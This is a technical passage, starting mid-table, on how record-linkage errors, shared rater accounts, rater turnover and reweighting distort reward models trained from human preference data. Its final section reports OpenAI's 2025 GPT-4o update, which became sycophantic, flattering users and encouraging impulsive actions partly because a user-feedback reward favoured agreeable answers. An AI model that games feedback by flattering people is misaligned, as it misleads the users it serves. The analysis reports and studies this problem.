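| 20% | 0.71 ± 0.12 | 1.06 ± 0.34 | 32% | 97% |
| 30% | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 1.09 ± 0.47 | 7% | 97% |

The mixture greatly reduces bias when there are many mismatches, but its estimates vary so much that any one of them is typically no closer to the truth. With 30% mismatches, the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variation, is 0.48 with the mixture and 0.42 without it. More data would reduce the variation but not the bias that remains without the mixture, so the mixture should do better in large datasets. Its confidence intervals are already much more reliable.

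Sometimes the error rate can't be estimated from the data. If an account judges only the joke comparison and chooses the joke 6.8% of the time, a gap of −2.62 with no misattribution fits exactly as well as a gap of −4 with 10% misattribution. To tell these apart, the reward model has to connect people's choices across comparisons, or the developer has to measure the error rate separately.

Slawski and colleagues encountered the same problem when they compared people's survey answers about nursing-home stays with insurance records. They deliberately included 59 likely mismatches among 359 records and supplied the error rate themselves. On a standard measure of agreement between the two sources, the correct links scored 0.657. The full data scored 0.613 without correction for mismatches and 0.663 with it.

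### When errors depend on the data

The mixture treats a misattributed judgment as coming from a random member of the population, which is wrong if misattribution is more common for some types of rater. Linking accounts by device could cause this, because workers who share computers would produce more false matches than those who work alone.

Suppose wrong links are three times as common among people offended by the joke as among everyone else, and these errors shuffle judgments among the affected accounts. Offended people would then supply 56% of the misattributed judgments, despite being 30% of the population. Those judgments would favour the joke 33% of the time, rather than the mixture's assumed 51.7%.

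Bukke and Slawski's 2025 method replaces the population average with a weighted average of the model's predictions for each record. Records more likely to have a wrong link get more weight. In a simulation where 22% of links were wrong on average and the errors depended on the predictors, one coefficient had a true value of 2. Its average estimate was 1.70 without correction, 1.89 with the earlier mixture and 2.00 with the new method. The new method compares every record with every other, so it took up to a few minutes for 1,000 records, while the earlier one took less than a second.

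The results were less consistent on real data. Bukke and Slawski took 1,000 people from an Italian survey, introduced errors that depended on income, and estimated the slope for predicting 2010 income from 2008 income. Without errors, the slope was 0.81.

| Mismatched records | Without correction | Earlier mixture | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
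| 30% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

At error rates of 5% and 15%, both corrections made the estimate worse. At higher rates they helped a lot, but the new method beat the earlier one only at 50%. Bukke and Slawski suggest that prior information about the error rate might prevent overcorrection. In their test, setting an upper limit on the error rate in a version of the earlier mixture improved its estimate at 5% from 0.89 to 0.82. The study covered only linear regression, so it is unclear how the new method would perform on choices between two responses.

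### The danger of linking accounts that vote alike

Bukke and Slawski exclude the case where linkage errors depend directly on the outcome, which for raters is the vote. In that case, the correctly linked records may show a different relationship from the one in the population. The true relationship for the wrongly linked records seems impossible to recover without further assumptions, even if one knows which links are wrong.

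A developer would create this problem by linking accounts because their votes are similar, since different people of the same type also vote alike. The developer may be tempted to do this if the dataset contains no device or payment information. Suppose two accounts have both rejected the same twenty jokes, each with the reward gaps of the original example. Two votes on a joke agree 71% of the time if they come from one person and 50% of the time if they come from two random people, so each agreement multiplies the odds of a match by about 1.43. Twenty agreements multiply the odds by about 1,200, enough to turn prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into a probable match.

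The multiplication is wrong because the votes are not independent. Once we know both accounts belong to offended people, they will probably agree on the next joke whether or not they have the same owner. The correct ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because the votes show only that both accounts belong to the same 30% of the population. If people within a type have identical preferences, we cannot tell them apart by their votes, however many we collect.

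Linking accounts by their votes can also make a minority look much smaller than it is. Suppose 1,000 people have one account each and judge the same twenty jokes. If a developer merges all accounts with identical votes, the 300 people who are offended become about 35 apparent people, because most of them reject every joke. The 700 who enjoy the jokes vote less consistently, so they still appear as about 690. The offended share falls from 30% to about 5%. Even if the developer measured every gap correctly, the average over apparent people would be about +0.76 instead of −0.5.

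Measuring people's consistency after linking their accounts this way uses the same evidence twice. Suppose 1,000 people have no preferences and answer ten questions at random. About 490 pairs of accounts will agree on all ten by chance. The true variance in people's choice probabilities is zero, but if the developer treats these as linked pairs, the estimate will be 0.25, the highest possible value, which would mean that people are split into two firmly opposed camps.

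Setting aside some comparisons before linking would reveal this mistake, because the falsely linked accounts would agree on only about half of them. It would not reveal a false link between two people of the same type, because they would agree on those comparisons too. A model that infers people and types together could use each vote just once, but it would still need other evidence, such as payment details, to distinguish people with the same preferences.

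## Separating several people behind one account

The account rater_17 holds judgments by both Ana and Ben, so record linkage can't repair it. A developer would have to split the account by deciding, as each judgment arrives, whether it came from Ana, Ben or somebody new. Radar engineers face a similar problem because radar detections are unlabelled, and a tracking system has to work out which aircraft produced each one. Engineers call this step data association, and their methods also apply to shared accounts.

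| Target tracking | Shared account |
|---|---|
| Track of one target | One person using the account |
| Position | That person's preferences, such as a reward gap |
| Detection | Judgment |
| False detection | Careless or random click |
| New track | New user of the account |

The tracking studies below used simulated targets, so their results only suggest what would happen with raters.

### Dividing a judgment between the candidates

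Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, studied a single target with several detections near its predicted position. Most trackers at the time picked the nearest detection and treated it as certainly correct, which made them overconfident and could cause them to lose the target. Bar-Shalom and Tse used every plausible detection, weighted by its probability β(i) of having come from the target:

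new estimate = prediction + W × Σ β(i) × (detection i − prediction).

Here W determines how strongly the tracker responds to new detections. The weights can add up to less than one, because every detection might be false. The estimate of the target's position also becomes more uncertain when the detections disagree. With four candidate detections, the method needed only 1.8 times as much computation as the nearest-detection method.

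Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) extends this to several targets. It considers every assignment of the current detections to the targets, assuming that each target produces at most one detection and each detection comes from at most one target. The weight for a target and a detection is the total probability of all assignments that pair them.

For a shared account, suppose Ana enjoys the joke in the earlier example and chooses the answer containing it (A) with probability 0.73. Ben finds it offensive and chooses A with probability 0.02. They are equally likely to be using the account, and someone chooses B. The probability that it was Ana is

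0.269 / (0.269 + 0.982) ≈ 0.215.

The tracker therefore counts the judgment as about a fifth Ana's and four fifths Ben's. If its estimate for each person is based on ten earlier judgments, Ana's estimated chance of choosing the joke falls from 73% to 71.5%, and Ben's from 2% to 1.9%. EM makes the same calculation to sort accounts into types, but the tracker applies it to each judgment within one account.

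Repeating this update on separate answers to one question would not reliably distinguish Ana from Ben, and EM on single anonymous answers has the same problem. Separating sources is easier in radar because two detections in the same scan must come from different targets, whereas an account usually produces one judgment at a time.

If the same person gives every judgment in a sitting, the tracker can make up for this by multiplying the probabilities together. After four choices of B in one sitting, the probability that the person was Ben would be 99.4%, compared with 78.5% after one.

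### Keeping several explanations open

A later judgment can change which person most likely gave an earlier one. Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) allows for this by keeping several possible assignments of all the judgments so far. Brekke and Chitre (2018) call Donald Reid's 1979 version a milestone and say it calculates the probability of every feasible assignment. In their lecture notes *Target Tracking Le 4*, Hendeby and Karlsson (2019) define such an assignment as a division of the detections among existing targets, new targets and false detections. If judgments are treated as detections and users as targets, MHT can account for new users without a separate procedure.

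Suppose the account chooses B and then A in the same sitting, and there is a 10% chance that the other person took over in between. The four possible assignments have these probabilities.

| Who chose B | Who chose A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 67% |
| Ben | Ana | 27% |
| Ben | Ben | 6% |
| Ana | Ben | 0.2% |

Ben was the likely rater after the first judgment, but the second makes it more likely that Ana gave both, because Ben would almost never choose the joke. A tracker that had immediately assigned the first judgment to Ben could not have corrected the mistake.

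The number of possible assignments soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty judgments can be assigned to two known people in more than a million ways, and allowing for unknown people adds many more. MHT therefore has to prune. It can drop improbable assignments, such as the last one in the table, or settle who made the older judgments and keep alternatives only for recent ones.

Monte Carlo data association samples possible assignments instead of listing them all. The tracker might keep 1,000 simulated histories, each recording who gave which judgment. After the first choice of B, about 215 histories would assign it to Ana. When the next judgment arrives, the tracker copies the histories that predicted it well and discards many of those that predicted it badly. This can handle many more judgments than a full list, but after enough rounds of copying, most surviving histories share the same early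 assignments. If those assignments are wrong, the tracker may have no history left with the correct ones.

### When two people become one

Dividing judgments by probability has a well-known weakness called track coalescence, in which the estimates for two nearby targets merge. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. One target is at +1 and another at −1, and the radar detects both positions exactly but can't tell which target is at which. JPDA gives each target a 50% chance of being at either position, so it estimates that both are at the average, 0, where there is no target.

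They also show that if JPDA starts with identical beliefs about two targets, it has identical beliefs about them after every update. In practice, small differences may remain. In a simulation in *Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2014), two tracks merged when the targets were close but separated again once the targets moved apart. However, *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) notes that JPDA's estimates tend to stay at the midpoint between targets for a significant time after they meet.

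A rare user's preferences could disappear in a similar way. Suppose Ana gives 95% of the judgments on an account and Ben gives 5%. The tracker already knows Ana's preferences but nothing about Ben's, so it starts by assuming that he chooses the joke half the time. When someone rejects the joke, the probability that it was Ben is only

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.269) ≈ 0.09.

If the tracker divides 1,000 separate judgments this way, it attributes about 91% of each of Ben's rejections to Ana. Ben's estimated chance of choosing the joke falls only from 50% to 47%, although the true figure is 2%. His estimated reward gap is −0.12 instead of −4, so he looks almost indifferent even though he finds the joke offensive. Ana's gap falls slightly, from 1 to 0.88. Going through the same judgments again would not improve these estimates.

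Grouping judgments by sitting helps here too. If someone rejects the joke five times in one sitting, the probability that it was Ben rises from 9% to 54%, even with the uninformative starting guess. A few such sittings would give him a recognizable profile. But if he answers only one question per sitting, the tracker may never identify him.

### Hard decisions and blurred identities

Assigning each judgment entirely to one person prevents this kind of merging but can exaggerate the differences between people. Kropfreiter and colleagues calculate the size of this effect, track repulsion, for two targets a distance d apart. The tracker gets one detection of each, with measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and always assigns the higher detection to the higher target. On average, the estimated distance is d + 2Δ, where

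Δ = e^(−d²/4) / √π − d × Q(d/√2),

and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If the targets are really at the same place, they appear 1.13 apart. If they are 1 apart, they appear 1.40 apart. A developer who sorted an account's sittings into those that liked jokes more and those that liked them less would create the same illusion. The two groups would seem to have different tastes even if one person had given every judgment.

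A tracker that keeps only the most probable assignment resists coalescence but copes badly with false detections and missed targets. In *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence*, Blom and Bloem (2000) designed a more selective pruning rule that handled all three problems in their simulations. However, Kropfreiter and colleagues write that its performance suffers when false detections and missed targets are common. Careless clicks and users who disappear for weeks could create similar conditions on a shared account.

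Kropfreiter and colleagues favour belief propagation, which approximates the assignment probabilities by passing information between targets and detections. In four simulated scenarios, it produced much less coalescence than JPDA and no repulsion. This is partly because the approximation assigns too much probability to the most likely assignment, an error that helps keep the tracks apart but also makes the tracker understate its uncertainty.

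Even when the tracker has learned both people's preferences, it may mix up whose are whose. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to one profile being Ana's and the other Ben's. Their tastes then become so similar for a while that there is a 20% chance the tracker swaps the profiles. The 95% should fall to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and to 66% after a second such episode. If Ana then confirms her identity during a sitting that clearly matches one profile, that profile is hers and the other must be Ben's.

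The effect of swapping Ana's and Ben's profiles depends on how the developer uses them. The average of their rewards stays the same, but a personalized chatbot would start giving Ana the answers that suit Ben.

### Evidence from shared film and television accounts

The best direct evidence that ratings alone can separate people comes from *Guess Who Rated This Movie*. As well as fitting profiles to the merged household accounts, Zhang and colleagues tried to work out who had given each rating. They modelled a rating as

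rating = u · v + z + noise,

where v is a list of ten numbers describing the film, u is the person's taste for each of those features, and z is how generously the person rates in general. If one person gave all the ratings, plotting each film's features together with its rating produces points close to a single flat surface, or hyperplane. Two people with different tastes produce two such surfaces. Finding them is a problem called subspace clustering. One of the best methods was a version of EM that assigned each film entirely to the person whose profile predicted its rating better.

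To test how well the algorithm could do by chance, the researchers randomly split the ratings of each of the 544 individuals between two imaginary people. The algorithm matched more than 59% of these random assignments in less than 5% of cases. It exceeded 59% for 41% of the real households.

It did much better on 300 artificial households that paired random Netflix users, beating the equivalent threshold for 88% of them. Strangers may be easier to separate than people who live together, but the test was also easier because each user had rated at least 500 films and the researchers had chosen accounts that their own method classified as belonging to one person.

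A developer also has to decide which accounts to split. When a third of the accounts were shared, the method could flag about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 23% of single-user accounts. At the same error rates, if only a tenth of accounts were shared, three quarters of the flagged accounts would have only one user.

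The estimated number of shared accounts also depended heavily on the criterion. Among 54,390 Netflix accounts with many ratings, a standard statistical criterion labelled 32% as shared, while a more cautious one labelled 7%. The researchers had no record of who had used the accounts, so they could not check either figure.

Using a separate profile for each person, rather than one for the whole account, identified 14% more of each person's favourite films but made errors in predicting ratings about 14% larger. Household members rated most films similarly, so a single profile worked well for those films. Blending each person's profile with the account's overall profile improved both measures. A developer could blend reward models in the same way to reduce the damage from a mistaken split.

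Preference datasets usually contain much less information about each account than film-rating datasets do. Two of these film profiles together contain 22 numbers, more than the 19 comparisons from the median PRISM participant. A comparison between two answers also provides less information than a rating on a five-star scale.

Later recommendation systems also use the order of people's actions. In *Reinforcement Learning-enhanced Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that usually only one person uses a shared account at a time. Their system represents an account as several unobserved users and infers which of them is active from the account's most recent activity. This is similar to grouping judgments by the sitting in which they were made.

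*Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes a system that looks for "user roles", such as parents and children, rather than individuals. Sun, Ma and colleagues argue that roles are fewer and generally easier to tell apart. Their system recommended items better than earlier systems did, both on real smart-television logs and on Amazon records from different customers that they had merged at random. But better recommendations are only indirect evidence that it separated the household members, because a system can predict the next programme well without its roles matching real people.

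A similar problem arises when a system learns from people's actions instead of their choices between options. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. For example, a household robot that watches several unidentified people load a dishwasher can fit a mixture model in which each demonstration comes from one of them. A demonstration contains many actions by the same person, so it is more informative than a single judgment. But two people with different goals may act the same way, and one person may load the dishwasher carefully on Sunday and hastily on Monday.

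### One inconsistent person can look like two

People often contradict themselves, so conflicting judgments are weak evidence that an account has two users. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in PRISM, whose participants also scored individual responses on a 100-point scale. They started with pairs of scores that the same participant gave for very similar prompts, then applied increasingly strict filters.

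| Requirement added | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Same participant, very similar prompts | 683 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses | 65 |
| Same AI model | 44 |

Requiring identical responses caused the largest drop after the second step. In 70 of the 135 pairs with identical prompts, the participant had scored two different responses, which may justify the different scores. The last 44 pairs are much stronger evidence of inconsistency. Their scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

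The researchers classified these 44 pairs by reading them. In 25, they saw no plausible basis for a real preference. One participant typed "Hello", received the same short greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed a judgment on the spot and could reasonably have gone either way. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four pairs suggested inattention or confusion about the task, and one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

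This classification assumes that each PRISM account belonged to one person. Nothing suggests otherwise, but two people sharing an account could have produced the same scores. The scores may also have depended on the other responses that participants saw at the time. A tracker that can add users could therefore assign the three scores for the greeting to three different people, even if one person gave all three.

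Repeated questions can help distinguish a shared account from an inconsistent person. If Ana and Ben use their account equally but in separate sittings, two answers to the joke question in the same sitting will agree 79% of the time, while answers from two randomly chosen sittings will agree only 53% of the time. If one person uses the account and chooses the joke at random 37.5% of the time, both figures will be 53%. This test would also be unreliable if people remembered their earlier answers.

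This test would still not distinguish two people from one person whose preferences depend on the situation. Someone might enjoy jokes in the evening but not at work, and be consistent within each sitting. A developer would need other evidence, such as a confirmed login, to tell these cases apart.

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know whether an account has two users or one user whose mood changes. A chatbot that recognizes a work session can leave out the joke whether the user is Ben or Ana in a serious mood. But the distinction matters if the developer averages rewards over people, because splitting Ana into two people would give her twice as much influence.

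### Acting when it is unclear who is present

A household assistant has to act even when it can't tell who is in the room. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that such assistants represent the reason for their uncertainty as well as its size. An assistant may not know what one person prefers, may not know who is present, or may know that the people present want incompatible things. These cases can lead to similar predictions but call for different actions.

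If the assistant doesn't know someone's preference, it could ask them. If preferences conflict, it could point out the disagreement, suggest a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household has agreed on. If it doesn't know whom its action will affect, it might wait until it does. Keeping each person's preferences separate would also help stop the assistant from assuming that the whole household wants what its most frequent user wants.

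The proposal also covers people with no stable preference. If someone's choices are still inconsistent after many observations, asking more questions may not help. The assistant could instead alternate between acceptable options. The paper proposes a research direction and does not test a working assistant.

The joke example shows why the source of the uncertainty matters. Suppose the assistant predicts a 37.5% chance that the listener would choose the joke. If this is because the listener is equally likely to be Ana or Ben, telling the joke has an expected value of (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5 compared with leaving it out, so without further information the assistant should leave it out. If it could find out who was there, it could tell the joke only to Ana, for an average gain of 0.5. Asking would be worthwhile if the interruption lowered the value by less than that. If the 37.5% instead described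 one known person who mildly disliked the joke, asking who was there would gain nothing.

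## When the population of raters changes over time

Developers may collect feedback for years, and the pool of raters changes during that time. Suppose a developer asks raters about the joke in spring, when 30% of them find it offensive, and again in autumn. By then, most of the offended raters have quit, and only 10% of the raters find the joke offensive. The joke's share of judgments rises from 52% to 66%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.07 to 0.66, although nobody has changed their mind. With the same penalty weight of 0.1 as before, ideal training would then multiply the odds of the joke by about 750 instead of doubling them.

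### Three explanations for the same change

The same rise could have other causes. The offended people may have stopped minding the joke, or the developer may have switched to a language model that writes milder jokes, so the same people are now judging a different response.

| What happened by autumn | Joke's share of judgments | Fitted gap | Average gap in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
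| Nothing | 51.7% | +0.07 | −0.5 |
| Most offended raters quit | 66.0% | +0.66 | −0.5 |
| Offended people became indifferent | 66.2% | +0.67 | +0.7 |
| A milder joke left the same people indifferent | 66.2% | +0.67 | +0.7 |

If the offended people kept a very slight dislike of the joke (a gap of −0.03), the shares would match exactly under both explanations, and no amount of anonymous data could distinguish the two. But the explanations lead to opposite decisions, because the population as a whole is still better off without the joke if raters quit, and better off with it if people stopped minding it.

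A developer can rule out a change in the responses by asking about a fixed set of comparisons in every period, which also keeps the alternatives the same. Distinguishing new raters from changed minds takes information about the raters. If the developer knows their types, the change in the pooled share is

Σ (s′ − s) × p + Σ s′ × (p′ − p),

where s and s′ are a type's share of the raters before and after, and p and p′ are how often that type chooses the joke. The first sum is the effect of who answered, and the second is the effect of changed minds. Suppose the offended share falls to 20%, and the offended people who remain soften from a gap of −4 to −1. The joke's share then rises by 12 percentage points, 7 from the departures and 5 from the softening.

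### Asking the same people again

A panel, a group of people who answer repeatedly, can distinguish the explanations even if nobody knows each person's type. Suppose 1,000 people answer in spring and 222 of the 300 offended people then quit. The remaining 778 choose the joke about 66% of the time in both periods. Between the two periods, about 139 of them switch to the joke and 139 switch away from it. If nobody had quit and the offended people had instead become indifferent, about 285 of the 1,000 would switch to the joke and 140 would switch away from it.

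A change in who answers a poll can look like a change in opinion. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) studied the 2012 American presidential campaign, when Mitt Romney seemed to gain sharply on Barack Obama after their first debate. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, Obama's nine-point lead disappeared. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. The debate might have changed people's memories along with their voting plans, or Pew might have reached fewer of Obama's 2008 voters. Pew interviewed a separate sample each time, so its data could not distinguish between these explanations.

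The researchers therefore ran a panel on the Xbox gaming platform and analysed responses from 83,283 people, who gave about four interviews each. After the debate, Democrats became less likely than Republicans to take part. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent swing. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), a blog post about the study, fewer than 2% of respondents changed their vote preference in the last month of the campaign, and changes in who responded explained two thirds of the apparent swings.

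Opinions about chatbot answers may be less stable than party loyalties, so these figures may not apply to preference data. Researchers could make a similar comparison with the 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years.

If a worker rents out an account over the summer, the new user's answers will look like a change of mind. A panel also provides no information about people's opinions after they leave.

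Even the same person may answer differently for temporary reasons, such as being tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that judgments vary with the rater's state, whereas the usual assumption is that each judgment is a noisy sample of a stable preference. The proposal is hard to check because typical datasets don't record that state. Timestamping each judgment would at least show whether answers change over a long shift.

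### Weighting raters to a target population

If the raters have changed but the population hasn't, a developer can give more weight to the people who have become rare. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends four steps:

1. Identify the characteristics that affect both who takes part and how they answer.
2. Collect those characteristics from the raters, and find the matching figures for the population in a census or a good survey.
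3. Calculate weights that make the raters match the population.
4. Use the weights in training.

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the raters. In the autumn data, each offended rater gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and everyone else gets 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. The joke's weighted share returns to 51.7% and the fitted gap to 0.07. Weighting therefore corrects for the change in who answered, but not for the error that pooling had already caused in spring.

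Different weights could correct that too. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training can produce any weighted average of people's preferences if the developer can weight each person's judgments separately for every comparison. In the joke example, giving the offended people about half the total weight would produce a gap of −0.5. If everyone counts equally, at most one set of preferences can fit the pooled choices exactly, whichever comparisons the developer emphasizes. But the developer would already need to know people's preferences to calculate the right weights, so the result shows what identities make possible but isn't a practical method.

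Weighting also reduces precision. With 1,000 autumn raters, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 690 equally weighted raters. If only ten of the 1,000 (1%) were offended, each of them would need a weight of 30, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 105 equally weighted raters.

The developer also has to decide which population the raters should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, so it doesn't matter whether they represent the public. They may provide evidence, in which case the best raters are experts for difficult factual questions and a cross-section of the community for questions about its standards. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, which Coyne argues requires a random or representative sample of the population.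 The right target can also change. If the target is the product's users and only 10% of them now find the joke offensive, the developer should not weight the raters back to 30%.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to make PRISM's raters represent American adults. They set quotas for seven attributes, including age, religion and education, and drew 145 raters by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do. They trained one model only on this panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, weighted by each rater's chance of selection. An AI judge then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model beat a model trained on the unweighted data 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model beat it only 52.0%.

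Better representation does not explain why the panel did far better than the weights, because the researchers prove that the weighted training objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. They trained on only one panel, whose members may have happened to suit the test. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the American part of PRISM, so it matched American demographics using mostly people from elsewhere.

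### Estimating small groups

Weighting becomes difficult when a developer wants to match several attributes at once. Gelman and colleagues divided voters by sex, race, age, education and state, which produced more than 6,000 combinations, or cells. In an ordinary survey, many cells would contain one person or nobody.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles this in two stages. First, a regression estimates the average answer in each cell from the cell's attributes. The estimate stays close to the cell's own average when the cell has plenty of data, and moves towards the estimates for similar cells when it has little. Post-stratification then averages the cells' estimates, weighting each by the cell's share of the target population.

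Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a similar method to rank 28 AI models from the judgments of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They write a rater's reward for model i as

θ(i) + [u(i, age) + u(i, ethnicity) + u(i, politics)] / √3,

where θ is the model's general score and each u is an adjustment for one of the rater's groups. To get a score for the whole population, they replace each adjustment with its average across groups, weighted by census shares. This averages rewards instead of choices. In the joke example it would give the correct −0.5, provided the census groups matched the two types. Because the adjustments simply add up, the formula can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

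Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. If a ranking website's visitors became older on average, this model could drop to a lower rank even if nobody's opinion of it changed.

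### When the people who leave are the ones who disagree

Both weighting and MRP assume that, within each group, the people who answer are like those who don't. This fails if people quit because of their preferences. Suppose 20% of people under 40 and 40% of older people find the joke offensive, and each age group is half the population. If three quarters of the offended people in each group quit, 9.7% of the remaining raters are offended. Weighting the age groups back to half each raises this to only 10.1%, far below the true 30%.

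Gelman and colleagues had the same problem. Their panel still showed a surge for Romney after they adjusted for demographics, because Democrats within each demographic group had become less likely to respond. The surge largely disappeared when they also adjusted for the party, ideology and past vote that participants had reported when they joined.

For AI feedback, a developer could ask everyone to judge a short set of comparisons when they join and then weight raters by those first answers. The weights should not depend on current answers, because if some offended people had really changed their minds, it would look as though too few offended people were taking part, and weighting would cancel the change. This method needs a pseudonym that links each rater to their first answers, but no names. It also needs an estimate of how the target population would answer the same comparisons, which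 requires at least one representative survey.

Weighting can't correct for a group that has left completely, because there are no judgments to weight. MRP would still produce an estimate, but it would have to extrapolate the missing group's preferences from everyone else's. If all the offended people quit, it might estimate their gap as close to +1, and so the population average as +1 instead of −0.5. Reusing the group's spring judgments would give the right answer if those people had not changed their minds. The autumn data can't show whether they have, so the developer would need to find some of them and ask.

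### Giving recent judgments more weight

If people's preferences really do change, old judgments can mislead. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO by multiplying each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the current period, t is when the person made the judgment, and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a judgment loses half its weight about every 14 periods. The method needs the date of each judgment but not the identity of the rater.

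The theory assumes that the total change in preferences stays below a known limit. The bound on the reward lost by the trained model shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

In one test, opinions moved gradually over 100 simulated periods from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted method correctly predicted more than 60% of preferences in the final period, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, where preferences changed suddenly near the end, the difference was as large as 20%. The discounted method also matched ordinary DPO when preferences did not change.

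The researchers simulated gradual change by blending two countries' survey answers. A rater pool that slowly replaced Americans with Germans would produce the same data, and the method would respond the same way. In the joke example, suppose the developer has 100 weeks of data and most of the offended raters quit 20 weeks ago. Ordinary training gives a gap of 0.18. Discounting with γ = 0.95 raises it to 0.44, even further from the population's average of −0.5. Discounting therefore helps when people have changed their minds, but makes the estimate worse when the raters have become less representative.

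A developer who knows the raters' types can avoid this by letting each type's preferences drift while keeping its share of the population fixed. The simplest version assumes that a type's reward gap changes by a small random amount each period. New judgments update the estimate of that gap. If a type stops answering, its estimate stays the same but becomes less certain. With typical weekly changes of 0.1, the gap could easily have moved by 0.5 after 25 weeks.

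### Replacing old raters with new ones

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes keeping an AI system up to date by regularly recruiting new raters. The developer first fits a low-rank reward model to a large dataset and then keeps its shared patterns fixed. Each new rater answers a few comparisons, which determine that person's mix of the patterns. The resulting personal reward models form a jury that ranks the AI's possible answers and votes on which one to give. The developer drops each juror after a fixed number of periods, ω.

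Freedman proves an upper limit on the distance between the jury's preferences and the current population's. The limit has three parts: errors in estimating the jurors' preferences, chance differences between the jury and the population, and staleness, which is at most (ω − 1)δ/2 if the population's preferences change by at most δ per period. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger, which reduces the chance differences, but it also makes the jury's opinions older.

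The proof treats people changing their minds the same as people joining or leaving the population. It can do this because it assumes that each group of new jurors is a random sample of the current population. If offended people stopped signing up, this assumption would fail, and after ω periods the jury would contain none of them.

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values chosen by hand. The estimated reward models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly, and juries from different centuries usually chose different answers. However, Freedman also supplied the reward patterns, so the test doesn't show whether patterns learned from old data could represent a new kind of disagreement.

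### How much the mix of raters changes a trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), measured the effect of taking feedback from different groups. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on gender-related topics. They then used DPO to train separate versions of seven language models on ratings from each group in three pairs: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Within each pair, they used the same number of ratings from both groups.

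An AI judge scored models trained on liberals' ratings about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin. The judge also scored models trained on women's ratings about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. In the survey, men had rated the responses as less toxic than women had, and conservative and Black participants had rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. Stricter raters may therefore have taught the models more.

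These experiments replaced one group entirely with another. If the effect is proportional, moving 20% of the ratings from one group to the other would change the scores by about one point or less. How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while using only the majority's rating reduced it by 16. Raters within the same group also disagreed a lot, so demographic groups were poor substitutes for types.

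### User feedback and GPT-4o

A developer can also change the rater population suddenly by adding a new source of feedback. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

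OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave more detail. The model update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

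The thumbs data were therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI did not estimate how much they contributed or blame the particular users who had clicked. People who choose to rate answers may differ from other users, and they rate answers to their own questions, so adding their feedback can change both the raters and the prompts. But a representative sample of users might also have preferred the flattering answers, in which case weighting would not have helped.

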